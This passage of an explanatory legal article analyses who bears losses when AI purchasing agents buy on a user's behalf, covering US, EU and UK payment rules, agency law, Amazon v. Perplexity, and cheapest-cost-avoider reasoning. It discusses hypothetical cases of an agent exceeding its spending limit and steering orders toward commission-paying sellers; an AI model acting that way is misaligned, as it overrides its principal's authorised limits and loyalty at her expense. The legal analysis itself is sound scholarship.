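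| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (mainly business transfers) | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | Nothing |

Regulation Z lets customers dispute a charge, but not over the quality of work they have accepted. Mira also has to dispute the charge within 60 days of the statement, and electricians might take six months to report errors. She can separately raise a contract claim against the card company for whatever she hasn't yet paid, but generally only if the purchase was more than $50 and the seller is in her state or within 100 miles of her home. That would exclude most translators an AI agent finds online.

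If Mira runs a business, she may lose even these protections, because Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal purposes and Regulation Z's dispute rights cover consumer credit. A payment through x402 may leave her with even less protection, since there is no card company to reverse it.

### Consent under EU and UK rules

Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. Records showing that somebody used her credentials don't by themselves prove that she consented. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has similar rules, with a £35 maximum.

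Most online payments in the EU and UK require the customer to confirm the specific amount and payee. An agent that has only Mira's card number would therefore often have to ask her to approve the $900. If she approves it without reading, she has still consented. She can also consent to a series of payments in advance, so a broad mandate could make an unwanted purchase authorised. A bank might argue that she was grossly negligent in giving an AI agent her password, but how courts will treat that argument is unsettled.

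UK law gives credit-card customers much better protection against bad work. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company is jointly liable with the seller for a breach of contract if the item's price is over £100 and no more than £30,000. Mira could claim from the card company for a skimped £300 translation even after accepting the work. But the law requires a link between the card company and the seller, so she may lose this right if the deployer charges her card and then pays the translator itself.

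### Who pays, and who can recover

In all four failures, Mira usually pays first, because her money has left before anyone discovers the problem.

| Failure | Whom Mira can pursue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its limit | The deployer | Proving the limit; contract terms that cap liability |
| The agent follows instructions badly | The deployer, if it failed to take reasonable care | Vague instructions |
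| The deployer steers the order | The deployer, if it owes her loyalty | Discovering the commission |
| The translator cheats | The translator, or sometimes the card company | Proving that the work was bad |

The first failure is the easiest to prove if a signed mandate records the limit. The second involves what another Mondaq article calls "misauthorized" purchases, in which the agent is genuine and the seller acted in good faith, but the user disputes the result. In the payments alert's example, an agent books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every stated condition, but hardly any traveller would want it.

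Agency law would help Mira, because an agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes has to ask what the principal meant. The translator owes her nothing if it delivered the Parisian text her agent ordered.

Mira would have difficulty finding out about steering. A principal can generally recover a secret commission from a disloyal agent without proving that the commission harmed her, and Kolt notes that the agent must show that it disclosed enough. If this rule applied to the deployer, the burden of proof would fall on the party that knows about the commission.

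A translator that uses a cheaper process than it promised has broken its contract, but errors in the translation don't prove that it did so. Mira would have a stronger claim if the contract promised an accurate text instead of a particular process, because she would only need to prove the errors. She should also check who placed the order, because if the deployer bought the translation in its own name, she may have no contract with the translator.

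### Should agency law apply to AI agents?

Kolt argues that agency law offers useful principles for governing AI agents because it already deals with vague instructions and hidden conflicts of interest. Under its duty of loyalty, users wouldn't have to forbid every possible abuse. When Mira tells her agent to "get this manual translated," she doesn't forbid it from choosing a partner for its commission, but the duty would bar the agent from exploiting that omission at her expense.

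Human agents must tell their principals important facts that they know or should know. Kolt also acknowledges that this duty is hard to apply to an AI agent, because researchers can't yet reliably determine from the model what the agent knows.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would use the law to identify harms, then prevent those harms through engineering. Software usually orders things through an API, which determines what requests another system will accept. One fear they discuss is that an agent will try to buy a thousand pizzas. The restaurant's API could refuse the order or ask a person to confirm it. They also worry that treating software like a human representative supports claims that it has general intelligence or even consciousness.

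Engineering is the better remedy for the first failure, because a payment system can refuse a $900 charge before anyone loses money. It does much less to prevent steering, because the interface can't distinguish a $400 order placed with the deployer's partner from a normal one. Training for loyalty, which Desai and Riedl also favour, could help, but it gives Mira no claim to compensation when it fails.

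Courts can hold a company responsible without treating its software as a person. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which was liable after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The chatbot spoke for the airline to a customer, and Mira's agent speaks for her to the translator, so by analogy she might have to honour what her agent promised.

It makes more sense to apply agency duties to the deployer than to the AI agent, because the deployer has assets and controls the instructions and the commissions. But an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and a deployer can write in its terms that it only supplies software. Lawmakers could close that gap by imposing a duty of loyalty on any company that sells a purchasing agent, whatever its contract calls the relationship.

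### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent may not be allowed to buy from a particular seller, even with its user's full permission. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California law.

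On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a ban pending the outcome of the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect, because the appeals court suspended it on 16 March, a day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

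Lawyers initially read the injunction broadly. One Mondaq article concluded that a merchant's ban overrides a user's permission, and that the agent's creator, and possibly the user, could face criminal liability.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the user "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

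The decision doesn't settle whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law, and it leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms with customers. On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, according to Yona. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

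Amazon then amended its lawsuit and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December, a judge had cut some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

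In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate its Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's complaints were all about Meta, even though the conditions bind the shopper.

A user's permission may protect an agent's maker from a hacking claim without obliging any merchant to accept the agent. If a translation marketplace had similar terms, Mira could be the one who broke them and lost her account. Deployers may also try to extend the idea that the assistant is the user's tool to argue that users should pay for its mistakes. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether they should.

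### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent.

Suppose an agent buying for Mira overspends by $500 on one order in 1,000, an average loss of 50 cents per order. The deployer could prevent this for one cent per order by having the payment company enforce the spending limit. If Mira instead approved every payment herself and caught two-thirds of the errors, she would spend 4.4 cents' worth of time per order and still lose about 17 cents, for a total of about 21 cents. The deployer should bear the loss because it can prevent it at a lower cost, but Regulation E leaves the loss with Mira unless she can recover it.

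Regulation E's rule makes more sense when someone lends a card to a relative, because the cardholder chose the relative and the bank couldn't know what they had agreed. With a mandate, the payment company can know the limit. According to the payments alert, Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instructions, enforce matching controls and keep records. Following those rules protects a company from Visa's fines but doesn't determine what it owes the user.

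Mira should bear the loss when only she knows the missing fact, because she can prevent the mistake most easily. Mentioning Quebec would have taken her a few seconds. But if the agent can detect that the destination is missing and could get it with one short question, the deployer should bear the loss for the agent's failure to ask.

Only the deployer can prevent itself from steering purchases toward sellers that pay it a commission. If users rarely find out about the steering, making the deployer repay the commission isn't enough to deter it. The penalty, like a bond against steering, has to be large enough to account for the cases that go undetected.

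The translator can best prevent its own cheating, but suing it over a $400 order may cost Mira more than she would recover. The deployer can pursue the translator more easily because it can pool evidence from many orders and withhold future work. One solution is to make the deployer refund Mira first and then recover the money from the translator.

Such a refund would also discourage steering. Suppose both translators charge a fixed $400, so the expert can offer the deployer up to $150 in commission and the cheap translator up to $350. The table shows how much of these commissions the deployer could keep on average, after refunds it can't recover.

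| Refund for a flawed translation | Flaws that come to light | Expert gets the order | Cheap translator gets the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $150 | $350 |
| $100 | All | $140 | $290 |
| $400 | All | $110 | $110 |
| $500 | All | $100 | $50 |
| $500 | Half | $125 | $200 |

Refunding the full price exactly offsets the advantage of choosing the cheap translator, and a slightly larger refund makes the expert the better choice. If only half the flaws are found, the refund has to exceed $800. But if refunds are generous, some users would demand one for a sound translation they regretted ordering.

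Contract terms can undo this allocation. Many consumer software contracts cap the company's liability at a small sum or the fees the customer has paid. With a $100 cap, the deployer could still keep up to $290 by choosing the cheap translator. Large merchants can also use contracts to make the deployer bear the risk of disputed orders, according to the payments alert, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A freelance translator could therefore do honest work and lose the payment because Mira's agent misunderstood her.

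In theory, users could pay more for a deployer that accepts liability. If the refund is $400 and the agent always finds an expert, the cover would cost about $40 per order, excluding administrative expenses. But users rarely read liability terms, and the deployer with the best cover may attract the people who write the worst instructions.

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't exclude liability for failing to do so. They also can't prevent the consumer from recovering the price she paid in an appropriate case. That price may be only a monthly subscription fee, far less than the cost of a ruined print run.

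None of these claims is worth making for a ten-cent data query. Refunds for purchases that small would have to be automatic, or a regulator would have to act for many users at once. Otherwise a deployer could profit from a million bad queries without any user losing enough to make a complaint worthwhile.
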